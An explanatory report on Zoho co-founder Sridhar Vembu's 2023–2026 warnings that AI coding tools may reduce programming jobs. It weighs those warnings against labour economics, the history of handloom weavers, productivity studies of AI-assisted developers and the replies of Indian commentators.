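# Sridhar Vembu's warnings about AI and programming jobs, 2023 to 2026

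## Vembu's argument that cheaper code could mean fewer programmers

Sridhar Vembu, born in Tamil Nadu in 1968, is the co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, and was its chief executive until January 2025. Since 2023 he has warned programmers, first of all his own staff, that AI will automate much of programming and may leave fewer paid jobs for software engineers. He has done so mostly in posts on X (formerly Twitter) and in talks with reporters. Vembu studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and at Princeton, then worked for Qualcomm in California. In 1996 he started a company called AdventNet with two of his brothers and other partners, which was renamed Zoho in 2009. Zoho sells software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription over the internet. It has more than 19,000 employees, and its revenue in the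 2025 financial year was about 123 billion rupees, or 1.5 billion dollars.

The Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam, in a 2026 report on Vembu's warnings, says IT has for decades been one of the main pillars of India's economy and employment. Much of the industry does software work for client companies and has traditionally charged by the number of engineers it assigns. A tool that lets one engineer do the work of several could therefore reduce the number of engineers these firms can bill for. In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *The money that would have gone to new employees*, Vembu wrote that the real issue was how to create jobs for a large young population in an uncertain world economy.

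### The 2023 warning and the question of who owns the AI

On 3 April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out, Vembu told reporters at Zoho's office in Tenkasi, Tamil Nadu, that programming jobs would be the first that AI threatened. Businessworld quotes him as having said so inside the company "for at least four to five years", because he had seen how much automation was possible in software development. That early date rests on his own recollection. Business Insider's *AI a serious threat to several programming jobs, says Zoho's Sridhar Vembu* (2023) includes ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the warning he had repeated over those years, which cannot be literally right because neither existed in 2018 or 2019.

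Businessworld also paraphrases his reason, which was that companies would soon stop needing large numbers of programmers because large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write text and code after training on large amounts of both, could learn code from one another and improve it. He did not present this as a plan for Zoho, and during the same visit he told the magazine that the company would accept lower profits, even losses for a time, to avoid layoffs.

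At that meeting he also made the comparison he has used ever since. *First job that AI will pose threat to is programming* (Chaudhary, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Programming is like weaving today and AI is like a powerloom." A power loom is a weaving machine driven by an engine, unlike a handloom, which the weaver works by hand and foot.

That spring Vembu also posted a broader argument on Twitter about an AI that could do every job. The fullest text of the post is a forum copy, *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*, and both Business Insider and Outlook India's *AI Can Pose A Threat To Programmers* (2023) quoted from the post on 3 April 2023. Vembu reasoned that if AI eliminated all jobs, it would have to be producing everything people need without human labour. He argued that free goods need not be bad, since air is free and nobody complains. But people without jobs would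 have no income to pay for anything that still had a price, and whether goods had a price would depend on "who owns the magical AI" and whether the owners could extract rent. His model for a good outcome was UPI, India's public instant payment system, which costs its users practically nothing. He wanted policymakers to impose strict openness requirements on AI and to call the bluff of any provider that threatened to leave India over them.

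Vembu's "magical AI" prediction differs from his power loom comparison, though he made both within days of each other. A "magical AI" would take everybody's job and make everything cheap, while a power loom shrinks one trade and makes cloth cheaper for everybody else. A programmer who loses work in the power loom scenario still pays the same for rent and food, and open access to AI models does little to change that.

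At the same time, Vembu signed a public letter with Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software industry group iSPIRT. Accounts differ on whom they were addressing. Business Insider described a letter to the central government. ThePrint's *Several organisations call for debate to create blueprint*, a news agency report, lists the addressees as researchers, policymakers, academics, industry leaders and civil society. Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It* mentions a separate proposal to the government by the same three people. The letter responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The three wanted India to use those months to draw up its own blueprint for AI.

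The letter is more hopeful than the remarks in Tenkasi. In the passages Outlook India quotes, the signatories saw a chance for a country with a median age of 29 to raise its labour productivity and skip stages of growth, and called technological progress "inexorable and overall beneficial". They also wrote that AI could put millions of jobs at risk "almost overnight". That same month, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024). It was describing its general policy, not replying to the letter.

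Vembu returned to the ownership argument in a June 2025 post, which Business Today's *'If all software engineers are out of work'* (2025) reports. He wrote that full automation of software was "nowhere close", then asked how people would afford the output of factories that employ nobody. He saw two possible solutions. Goods might become almost free, or the work that people still want from other people, such as nursing, child care, live music and restoring forests, might become well paid. Either way, he thought governments would have to crack down on technology monopolies.

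### What he added between 2024 and 2026

Vembu first gave numbers in an interview on 25 September 2024, at Zoho's user conference in Bengaluru. In the edited excerpts in The Federal's *Will Tenkasi model reach North India?* (2024), he put the productivity gains already visible at 30 to 50 per cent and thought a tenfold gain possible. He said the number of software engineering jobs might fall, and compared the change to the move from handlooms to power looms, which had "drastically reduced labour requirements". But he called himself optimistic. He said software development might stagnate while demand rose for people who work with customers and deliver something specific to them, a shift he said Zoho was already seeing. In 2024, then, he was forecasting a change in the mix of jobs at least as much as a loss of them.

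In May 2025, Vembu wrote on X that it "is not some birthright" for software engineers to earn more than mechanical or civil engineers, chemists or schoolteachers. He wrote that Zoho could not take it for granted that customers would keep paying for its products, a remark that Business Today's *'Don't take it for granted'* (2025) also quotes. He said the productivity revolution he saw coming from LLMs and the tools around them "could destroy a lot of software jobs". IANS's *Large language models to destroy a lot of software jobs* omits "could" from its headline and uses "will" in its opening sentence.

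By 2026 Vembu was applying the loom comparison to the present rather than the future. In January, after a Zoho engineer had built a security tool alone in a month, he likened ordinary software development to handloom weaving in the face of "powerful machine looms", according to Business Today's *'Machine looms have arrived'* (2026), which does not quote its headline phrase from his post. In February, following up a post that advised coders to consider other livelihoods, he said that software, like clothing, would be "plentiful", and that "weavers did not benefit from clothes becoming plentiful and cheap". *'Start Considering Alternative Careers'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he was also "not confident enough to assert" that the number of paid programmer jobs would grow or even hold steady. Economists might call this commoditization, though these press reports do not quote him using that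 term.

### When higher output per engineer costs jobs

If each engineer produces more, a given amount of software needs fewer engineers, but it also costs less, and customers may buy more of it. Cheaper software therefore means fewer programmers only if the amount customers buy grows less than each engineer's output.

The economist James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) works this out for cloth. Let L be the number of workers and A the output of each, so that total output is A × L. In a competitive market the price p falls to the labour cost of a unit, w/A, where w is the wage. Output equals what customers buy at that price, D(p), so L = D(p)/A. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e stays constant, raising output per worker by a factor of k multiplies purchases by k^e. Each worker makes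 k times as much, so the number of jobs changes by a factor of k^(e − 1). Jobs grow if e is above 1 and shrink if it is below.

Take Vembu's tenfold gain and 100 engineers. At an elasticity of 0.5, a price cut to one tenth raises purchases to about 3.2 times the old level. Engineers who each produce ten times as much can supply that with 32 people. At an elasticity of 1.5 purchases rise almost 32-fold and the work needs 316 people. The same sum with the smaller gains he reported in 2024 gives much milder results:

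| Price elasticity of demand | Jobs left of 100 if output per engineer rises by 30% | By 50% | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new purchases) | 77 | 67 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 82 | 32 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 114 | 122 | 316 |

People tend to have the top row in mind when they hear that one person can do the work of ten. Vembu does not believe in it either. IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026) reports that when he used that ratio in October 2026, he added that industries that could not afford software engineers before could now hire them. His claim implies that the elasticity is above zero, but not that it is above 1.

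The table rests on strong assumptions: wages and customers' incomes stay fixed, there is no foreign trade, labour is the only cost (so running the AI costs nothing), and customers receive the whole saving. The last assumption raises the ownership question from the 2023 post in a more practical form, because AI suppliers could keep part of the saving. Suppose they charged enough that a tenfold gain in output cut the price of software only to about a third (strictly, divided it by the square root of ten). At an elasticity of 1.5, purchases would rise 5.6-fold, and 100 jobs would fall to 56 instead of rising to 316 as they would under full competition.

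Two further assumptions matter more in the long run. The first is that elasticity stays constant, which Bessen does not think it does. People first buy cloth for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes, and buy it for curtains only once it is cheap. Price cuts therefore add many new uses at first, but hardly any once most needs are met. His rough estimates of elasticity for cotton in the United States fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and those for steel and cars fall just as steeply. The second assumption is that a person remains part of the process. If a machine replaces the worker completely, demand for the product no longer creates demand for the worker, and the formula stops applying. Bessen considered this rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributes the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation. But he was writing before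 LLMs could write working programs, and he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years.

### What happened to the weavers

Vembu's comparison fits British handloom weavers well. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson recount the weavers' history in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). By the mid-1820s a power loom did about seven and a half times the work of a handloom, and a boy minding two power looms could do up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Vembu's tenfold guess falls between those figures. Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and still had that many in 1831, but the number fell to 40,000 by 1850 and 3,000 by 1862.

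Handloom weavers' pay fell before their numbers did. In 1806 a weaver earned about 240 old pence a week, twice the wage in a cotton factory. By 1820 the figure was 99 pence, and real earnings had more than halved, while the number of weavers had risen by 56,000. Workers can keep their jobs for a while by accepting lower pay, which the table above leaves out because it holds wages fixed. The fall in pay supports Vembu's point about "birthright" more directly than his point about job numbers. Acemoglu and Johnson connect it with the spread of the power loom, but power looms can hardly explain all of it, since there were only about 14,000 in 1820. Handloom weaving was also easy to learn and cheap to enter, and thousands had taken it up when it paid well.

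Handloom weavers had crowded into the trade because machines had made yarn cheap. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work; by about 1795 it took 300. Cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and the years from 1780 to 1800 were the golden age of handloom weaving. Automating one step had made the next more valuable, which is roughly what Vembu expected in 2024 for people who deal with customers. The weavers' advantage lasted until weaving was automated too. In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind, and Acemoglu and Johnson think it likely that the weavers' troubles were the reason.

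Jobs in British cotton factories rose from 126,000 in 1820 to 452,000 in 1862. Factory workers and handloom weavers together numbered 427,000 in 1831, 330,000 in 1847 and 455,000 in 1862, so the industry ended up with more jobs after a dip that lasted most of a working life. Many of the new jobs went to women and children, at lower pay than the weavers had once earned. In the early decades, the factories grew too slowly to take in many of the weavers.

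American employment figures look far better. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) finds that employment in US manufacturing grew along with productivity for a century or more before it fell. In cotton, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century and consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold. Dividing the two implies about three times as much labour. The decline came much later, with production jobs in mills weaving broad cotton and synthetic cloth falling from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. These figures cover textile production workers in general, including those who ran the new machines, so they could rise even if every handloom weaver lost their trade.

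The job changed for weavers who did run the machines. Bessen writes in *More/Better Machines* that a US weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth in an hour as one in 1802, by tending seven or eight power looms. Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2024) studied Japan's silk industry in the early twentieth century in *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Local Labor Market*. They find that plants that adopted power looms employed more men, probably for engineering tasks, and kept their women workers at higher wages, but that fewer women had jobs across the most mechanized districts.

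Vembu is right that weavers did not benefit from cheap cloth if he means Britain's handloom weavers. He would be wrong if he meant that power looms reduced the number of people making cloth, at least for the first several decades. The comparison makes it plausible that programmers' pay will fall and that they will face a painful change of trade, even if total employment in software grows. It does not show whether a programmer who directs AI tools is closer to the handloom weaver or to the woman minding eight looms in 1902, because that depends on how much supervision the tools turn out to need.

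The price of cotton also can't be used to estimate how much unmet demand for software remains. Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs, and the small firms and unserved industries in Vembu's October 2026 post would be such a case. But if each programmer produced ten times as much, new and existing buyers together would have to buy ten times as much software as they do now to keep the number of programmers unchanged.

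## What AI coding tools did at Zoho and in outside tests

In March 2025 Vembu wrote on X that he readily agreed with people who said AI would write 90 per cent of all code, because "90% of what programmers write is 'boiler plate'", meaning routine code that follows known patterns. Business Today's *'90% of what programmers write…'* (2025) reports that he used a distinction from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on managing software projects. Essential complexity is the difficulty of the problem itself, while accidental complexity is the difficulty added by the programmer's tools. Vembu thought AI was doing a great job of removing accidental complexity, but that people still had to deal with the essential kind.

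For an accounting program that adds sales tax to an invoice, someone has to decide which tax applies when a shop in Chennai sells to a company with offices in two states, and what to do when the customer returns half the goods. Those questions would be just as hard with pencil and paper, so they are essential complexity. The program also needs code that fetches the customer's record from a database, checks that the date field contains a date, and lays out the invoice for printing. That code exists only because of the tools, and thousands of other programs contain very similar code.

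A tool that writes 90 per cent of the code does not save 90 per cent of the work. Boilerplate takes less thought per line than other code, so it must take up a smaller share of the working day than of the lines. If AI eliminates a share f of an engineer's working time, output per engineer rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Brooks used the same calculation to show that removing all accidental difficulty would bring a tenfold gain only if that difficulty took up nine tenths of the effort. Vembu's 2024 estimate of gains between 30 and 50 per cent would fit a tool that saved between 23 and 33 per cent of an engineer's time.

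He also doubted that AI could go beyond known patterns. He wrote that AI could "make mincemeat" of patterns that people had already discovered, but that finding new ones took "taste" or "knowing where to dig", which was rare in humans too. He did not know whether AI could do it, or whether brute force could replace taste.

### Reports from Zoho's engineers

In August 2025 Vembu was using AI every day but did not trust it much with code. He had the five leading AI apps on his phone and said his web searches had fallen by 80 per cent. He said AI-generated code needed checks for security, privacy and compliance that were "neither easy nor fun", and that programmers who skipped them were "failing at their job". Business Today's *'AI may slow us down'* (2025) reports his view that these checks could cancel the time saved, and that AI might sometimes slow development. He encouraged Zoho's programmers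 to use AI mainly for learning and debate. He added that the company was running many experiments and that his views might change with the facts.

Four months later he gave a very different account. Jain (2025), in *AI helping Zoho engineers deliver weeks of work in a day*, reported on 12 December that an experienced Zoho engineer was finishing in a day features that would once have taken three weeks, a fifteenfold gain assuming a five-day week. Business Today adds that the engineer had worked for two decades, mostly on user interfaces that have to run fast, and that he supplied the structure of the code while the AI filled in the details. Several teams now use an internal tool that one of his less experienced colleagues "could not have built without AI". Zoho did not require anyone to use AI, and engineers still had to "review and approve all the code".

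The tools had improved in the meantime. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a version of its Claude model. In *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software engineering website martinfowler.com, a programmer with almost four decades of experience recalls last writing code by hand at about that time.

On 8 January 2026, Vembu described a security tool that an experienced engineer on his research team had shown him the day before. The tool was for assembly and machine code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. The engineer had built it "in his spare time over the past month" without Vembu knowing, according to the post reproduced by Storyboard18. NDTV's *I Was Blown Away* quotes Vembu's estimate that a team of three or four "would have taken a year at least". The engineer had not been keen on AI-generated code before Opus 4.5, which he called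 a game-changer. Business Today reports that Vembu likened him to an orchestra conductor who can perform a complex piece without any other musicians.

Three people working for a year put in 36 engineer-months and four put in 48, so the estimate implies that one engineer with AI did the work of 36 to 48. The words "at least" and "spare time" would make the ratio even higher. But nobody had a team of four build the same tool, so the year is Vembu's guess, made a day after a demonstration that had left him "blown away". The calculation also treats engineer-months as interchangeable, an assumption Brooks's book is famous for attacking. Team members spend time explaining things to one another, and a lone engineer saves that time with or without AI.

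Vembu also heard about this project because it had worked. An engineer whose spare-time experiment failed would have had little reason to show it to the chief scientist. Even if the ratio is right, it is weak evidence of the average gain. If one engineer in a hundred had one such month in a year, worth 42 ordinary months, and everybody else worked as before, the group's output would rise by about 3.4 per cent. In October 2026 Vembu gave a far lower ratio, ten to one, which he applied to "any job performed on the computer", and IANS reports that he called it a growing risk.

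Vembu's team was less enthusiastic about C++ code written by Opus 4.5, the model that the security engineer had called a game-changer. TelecomLive's *Zoho’s Sridhar Vembu points AI-generated code is ‘needlessly verbose’* also quotes him as "impressed and not Super Awed". The engineer and Vembu's team may both be right, because verbose code can work perfectly well and still take more work to read, which had worried Vembu in August. The team must have reviewed the code after the model's release in November 2025, but it is unclear whether they did so before or after the January post, so the review can't show that his enthusiasm faded.

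On 19 April 2026, Vembu said that the gains from AI were uneven across the development cycle, according to Business Today (2026). In another post, apparently from May 2026, he discussed what he called the software industry's "developer productivity paradox". TelecomLive's *‘Virtually no real understanding’* describes the post as part of the debate over whether AI makes developers more productive, but quotes the headline phrase without the sentence it came from.

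Vembu changed his mind about how fast AI can produce code some time between August 2025 and January 2026, and the release of a better model is enough to explain the change. He still seems to believe that people need to check the code. He also insisted on human review in his December post about the fifteenfold gain, and his April remark that the gains were uneven is consistent with both views.

### The C compiler and the Gita app

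On 6 February 2026, Vembu wrote that examples of AI-assisted productivity were "pouring in", in a post that Startuppedia reproduces. He gave two examples, both from outside Zoho, and then advised people who write code for a living to consider other work. One example was a compiler for the C programming language, which Anthropic had built with Claude. A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor. The Federal's *Zoho’s Sridhar Vembu warns coders AI boom* reports that Vembu called this one "not an easy engineering feat at all".

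*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one shared body of code. Each copy chose a task and reserved it by writing a small text file. When it finished, it merged its code with the others', deleted the file and started again in a fresh session. No agent was in charge, and none of the copies had internet access. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processors, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

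The compiler could not fully replace an ordinary one. Its code for one early step in starting Linux on PC processors came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so it relied on GCC, a long-established free compiler, for that step. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. GCC produced more efficient programs even with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

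Carlini spent most of his effort on tests that the agents could use to check their progress. When they reached the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the result failed to run, the problem was in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

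That solution depended on already having a correct compiler. The C standard specifies what each piece of C code must do, test suites check that it does, and GCC supplies a right answer in nearly every case. Much of what Brooks calls essential complexity had therefore been resolved before the agents started. A firm that orders a new accounting program can rarely provide anything comparable. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang. Lattner was generally impressed and thought the result looked like "a competent textbook implementation". That is a lot for two weeks' work, but a problem with textbook solutions can hardly test Vembu's doubt about new patterns.

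His other example was the 10 Minute Gita, an app for reading the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. The investor Anish Moonka had built it with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and, NDTV reports, without knowing how to code. By 10 February he was apologising to users. Inshorts' *Founder apologies after Gita app makes transliteration errors* quotes his admission that the second line of verses was missing. The translations were fine, but the app had cut off the Sanskrit text and its transliteration in many places. The program ran, so a purely technical test might well have passed it, and noticing the fault required knowing what a complete verse looks like.

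Two months earlier, Vembu had publicly rejected the idea that people like Moonka could replace Zoho. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written that Zoho would be the first company to lose its business to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI writes it. Tan asked why anyone would pay $30 a month per user when non-technical staff could soon build their own version "in a weekend". *Zoho Will Be First To Go Obsolete* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that Vembu replied by pointing to customer growth of more than 50 per cent. He asked why nobody had yet seen vibe-coded email, spreadsheet, accounting or messaging apps, and offered a bet that Zoho would "outshine and outlast" Tan's vibe-coding companies.

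Zoho's growth in 2025 does not refute Tan, whose prediction was about the near future. Moonka's app is weak support for Tan too. It displays a fixed text, with no tax rules or payroll to handle, and it still launched with half its verses missing. Vembu could consistently be impressed by the app in February and stand by his December bet. It is harder to see why he cited it alongside the compiler as a reason for professional programmers to look for other work, since few of them make a living from apps that simple.

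### Measured output

Studies of many programmers avoid the problem of hearing only about successes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers at a medium-sized company that, like Zoho, sells SaaS to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

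Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Because other things also changed over those months, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among co-workers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with continued use. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain at 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically firm. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

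The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but 12 per cent in older ones, which is too little to distinguish from no gain. Zoho has been writing software since 1996 and presumably has plenty of old code. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

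Vembu's worry about review was well founded, though reviewing did not cancel the gain. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and reviewers more often approved a change without comment. The company kept its gain partly by doing less of the checking that Vembu calls part of a programmer's job. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many defects, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

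A pull request is still some way from a product that a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the release of new versions. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete a task on their own. For developers who adopted all three, output changed as follows:

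| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer told MIT Sloan that programmers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. They can be right even though releases rose so little. Suppose a feature takes 40 hours, ten to write the code and 30 to decide what it should do, review it, test it and release it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, cutting it to one hour, the feature still takes 31 hours, and the same people can finish 29 per cent more features.

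Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. In a simplified version with one stage, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, both equal to 1 at the start. With equal weights, finished output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, finished output rises to 1.24 times its starting level. Even unlimited code would not raise output above 1.26 times that level.

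The Zoho security tool may have gone through hardly any of these later stages. Press reports describe one engineer working alone and mention no reviewers, release date or customers. A ratio of 36 or 48 is easier to believe for a project like that than for a product Zoho has to support for years.

The limit moves if AI also takes over the later stages. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, a third of the gain from all three tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Both sets of data end in the first half of 2026, and the tools have improved since then.

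Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found a broad increase from mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Either way, this is weak early evidence against the large unmet demand for software that would keep programmers in work. The figures leave out business and in-house software, which is what Zoho sells and what the new buyers described in Vembu's October 2026 post would presumably want.

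## The advice to find other livelihoods and how Indian commentators replied

Vembu gave his best-known career advice at the end of a bad week for Indian technology shares. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Wednesday, shares of Indian IT exporters fell 6.3 per cent, according to Kumar M and Tandon's *Anthropic's AI plug-ins shake India's staffing-intensive IT sector* (2026). Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026) reports that the Nifty IT index of Indian technology companies lost 6.4 per cent over the week to Friday 6 February, and that Infosys, one of the largest of those companies, lost 8.2 per cent. Those falls reflect investors' expectations of profits, which can drop without any job losses if companies have to charge less.

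Vembu posted on X that Friday in response to an app-maker's announcement. Startup Pedia (2026) reproduces the post, in which he wrote, "The quoted post is a Bhagwad Gita app." The Federal's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu warns coders to seek alternative careers amid AI boom* mentions as background that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written on 26 January about how fast AI was changing.

After citing the app and Anthropic's C compiler, Vembu advised "those of us who depend on writing code for a living" to think about "alternative livelihoods". He added, "I include myself in this", and said he wrote "with calm acceptance and embrace" and not in panic. He can hardly depend on writing code the way a salaried programmer does, but very cheap software would threaten him too, as an owner of Zoho.

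In his follow-up the same day, Vembu wrote only that he could not confidently assert that paid programming jobs would increase or even hold steady. Someone can say that and still think growth as likely as decline. He set no date for any job losses, gave no employment figures and did not write that software engineering was over. The advice to find other livelihoods doesn't need a firm forecast, though, because a programmer with a mortgage has reason to think about other work if there is a one in four chance of losing the present job.

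Some headlines changed Vembu's wording. The one on Kanchwala's report puts "Start Considering Alternative Careers" in quotation marks, although Vembu's word was "livelihoods". A career usually means a salaried profession, but a livelihood can also come from a farm or a temple, and the rest of his post was largely about lives of that sort. The Federal's headline changed considering to seeking, and people on X often repeated the advice without its qualifiers.

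### The two futures he worked out with Gemini

Vembu had held a long session with Google's Gemini chatbot about the economy after AI, and he shared the transcript. NDTV's *Start Considering Alternative Livelihoods* quotes him as saying it was "like having an extremely intelligent economic philosopher debating you". He also asked Gemini to criticise its own work and thought it did so very well, though a chatbot's criticism of itself is not an independent check. The session led him back to his 2023 question of who would own the technology and collect rent on it.

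In the hopeful future, AI makes most human technological skill redundant, and technology fades into the background "like digital watches today". People turn to "family, soil, water, nature, art, music, culture, sports, festivals and faith". Vembu thought this would suit small rural communities best and said he already lived that way. He said it would be a very good life if rural poverty could be solved, a condition that Business Today's *I include myself* (2026) also reports.

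An engineer whose skill has become redundant no longer earns a salary from it, so life in the village depends on one of the two solutions Vembu proposed in 2025, nearly free goods or good pay for the work that remains. Open Magazine's *Sridhar Vembu warns of AI's impact on jobs, flags monopoly problem* quotes him as calling the matter "fundamentally an economic distribution problem". In another post, he named forest rangers, local temple priests and classical musicians among those whose work would survive. Ganguly, in *Forest rangers, local temple priests, classical musicians*, describes these as vocations that people follow more for purpose than for pay. They would therefore do more to occupy people's time than to cover expenses such as medicine.

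An argument Vembu made in August 2026 raises another difficulty. Business Today's *Swiss teacher can buy an iPhone in days, Indian teacher needs months* (2026) reports his view that a region without advanced technology to trade for an iPhone must keep going into debt to the outside world. He cited Switzerland and Israel as small countries that had built such technology. A village of farmers and musicians would have the same problem whenever it bought a phone or paid for an AI service, unless those were nearly free too. So somebody in the region would still need the technological skill that is supposed to be redundant in the hopeful future, or the owners of AI would have to give AI away.

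Vembu called the bad future "centralised control", in which a few owners charge more for AI than it costs to supply and everybody else has to pay. This assumes that other people still have incomes. If nearly everyone lost their wages, the owners would run short of customers unless they traded mainly with one another or governments gave people money. Republic World's *Is The Economy For Humans Or AI?* (2026) reports that Vembu touched on this in a television interview on 18 February, when he asked "who will be doing the buying and selling eventually". He expected people to go on selling things to one another and getting paid if humans stayed in control.

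A reader quoted by NDTV thought the bad future was the default, because whoever holds the data and the computing power can charge for them. Vembu did not say in his post which future he thought more likely, but he attributed the hopeful one to "the optimist in me".

### The replies

In South First's *Vembu's 'alternative livelihoods' warning jolts coders* (2026), Raghu Ram Mahamkali, who runs KarPing AI Solutions, separated three questions he thought people were arguing about at once: capability (what AI can do), reliability (how often it does it correctly in real conditions) and economics (whether even imperfect AI changes costs enough to reshape jobs). He read Vembu's post as mainly an economic warning based on examples of what AI can do.

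That is a fair reading. The compiler and the app show what AI can build, but Vembu's argument needs further evidence to show an effect on anyone's livelihood, and Mahamkali notes that Vembu offered no labour-market data. Mahamkali's own forecast of fewer entry-level posts and heavier responsibilities also lacks data. His three questions are not fully independent either. He observes that drafting code is getting cheaper much faster than proving it correct, and customers have to pay for both.

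Akshay Saini, a well-known teacher of JavaScript programming, disagreed most bluntly. Kanchwala quotes him as calling the advice "a very bold statement to make considering his stature". That is a complaint about how an influential man should speak, and it leaves open whether Vembu was right. Mahamkali credits Saini with the fuller argument that building software includes choosing the problem, designing, debugging and taking responsibility, and that AI cannot be accountable when a system fails. This is a good reason to expect companies to keep some engineers, but it doesn't establish how many, since one accountable engineer might sign off work that used to employ five.

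Raghu Kishore Vempati, an engineering director at the IT services company Capgemini, called the advice premature and said it was "stretching it too far" to tell people to change livelihoods "because an AI can compile C code". But Vembu had been impressed that an AI had written a C compiler. Compiling C code is routine, and programmers have had software to do it for decades. Vempati also said the AI's work was "statistical reconstruction" rather than engineering. Even if he is right, a customer who needs a working program may not care how it was made, so calling it that does little to protect the engineer's pay.

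Vempati argued more persuasively that engineers "are never paid to type syntax" but to manage complexity, enforce security and design systems that last. Vembu would say much the same in April. Vempati also said that the hopeful future in Vembu's post took for granted an AI that meticulously ran supply chains, energy grids and information networks. Nothing in the post answers this objection. Six months earlier Vembu had not trusted AI-generated code without careful checks, and a society that let its technological skills lapse would have few people left to do them.

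The writer Arnab Ray expected AI to move programmers up to judgement and decisions about whole systems, just as they moved up to harder problems when compilers took over much of the work of programming in assembly. Ray was answering people who say software engineering is dead, which Vembu had not said. The precedent does count against Vembu's doubts about job numbers, because programming grew enormously after compilers arrived. But the new tools write the program, while a compiler only translates one that somebody has already written. How far the precedent applies depends on how much work remains beyond writing code and how much of that work AI can also do.

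*A Third Path, Paathuklam*, a personal blog post that credits AI as a co-writer, makes the case for growing demand. Its example is the Gita app, which added to the world's software without taking anyone's job, because its maker was never going to hire a developer. The example also fits Vembu's remark about clothing, since software became more plentiful but no programmer earned anything from it. The blog also quotes Zoho's chief evangelist, Raju Vegesna, who compared programmers to farmers who now watch a screen while the combine harvester works. He meant that the role changes but the job survives, though farming employs far fewer people than it once did.

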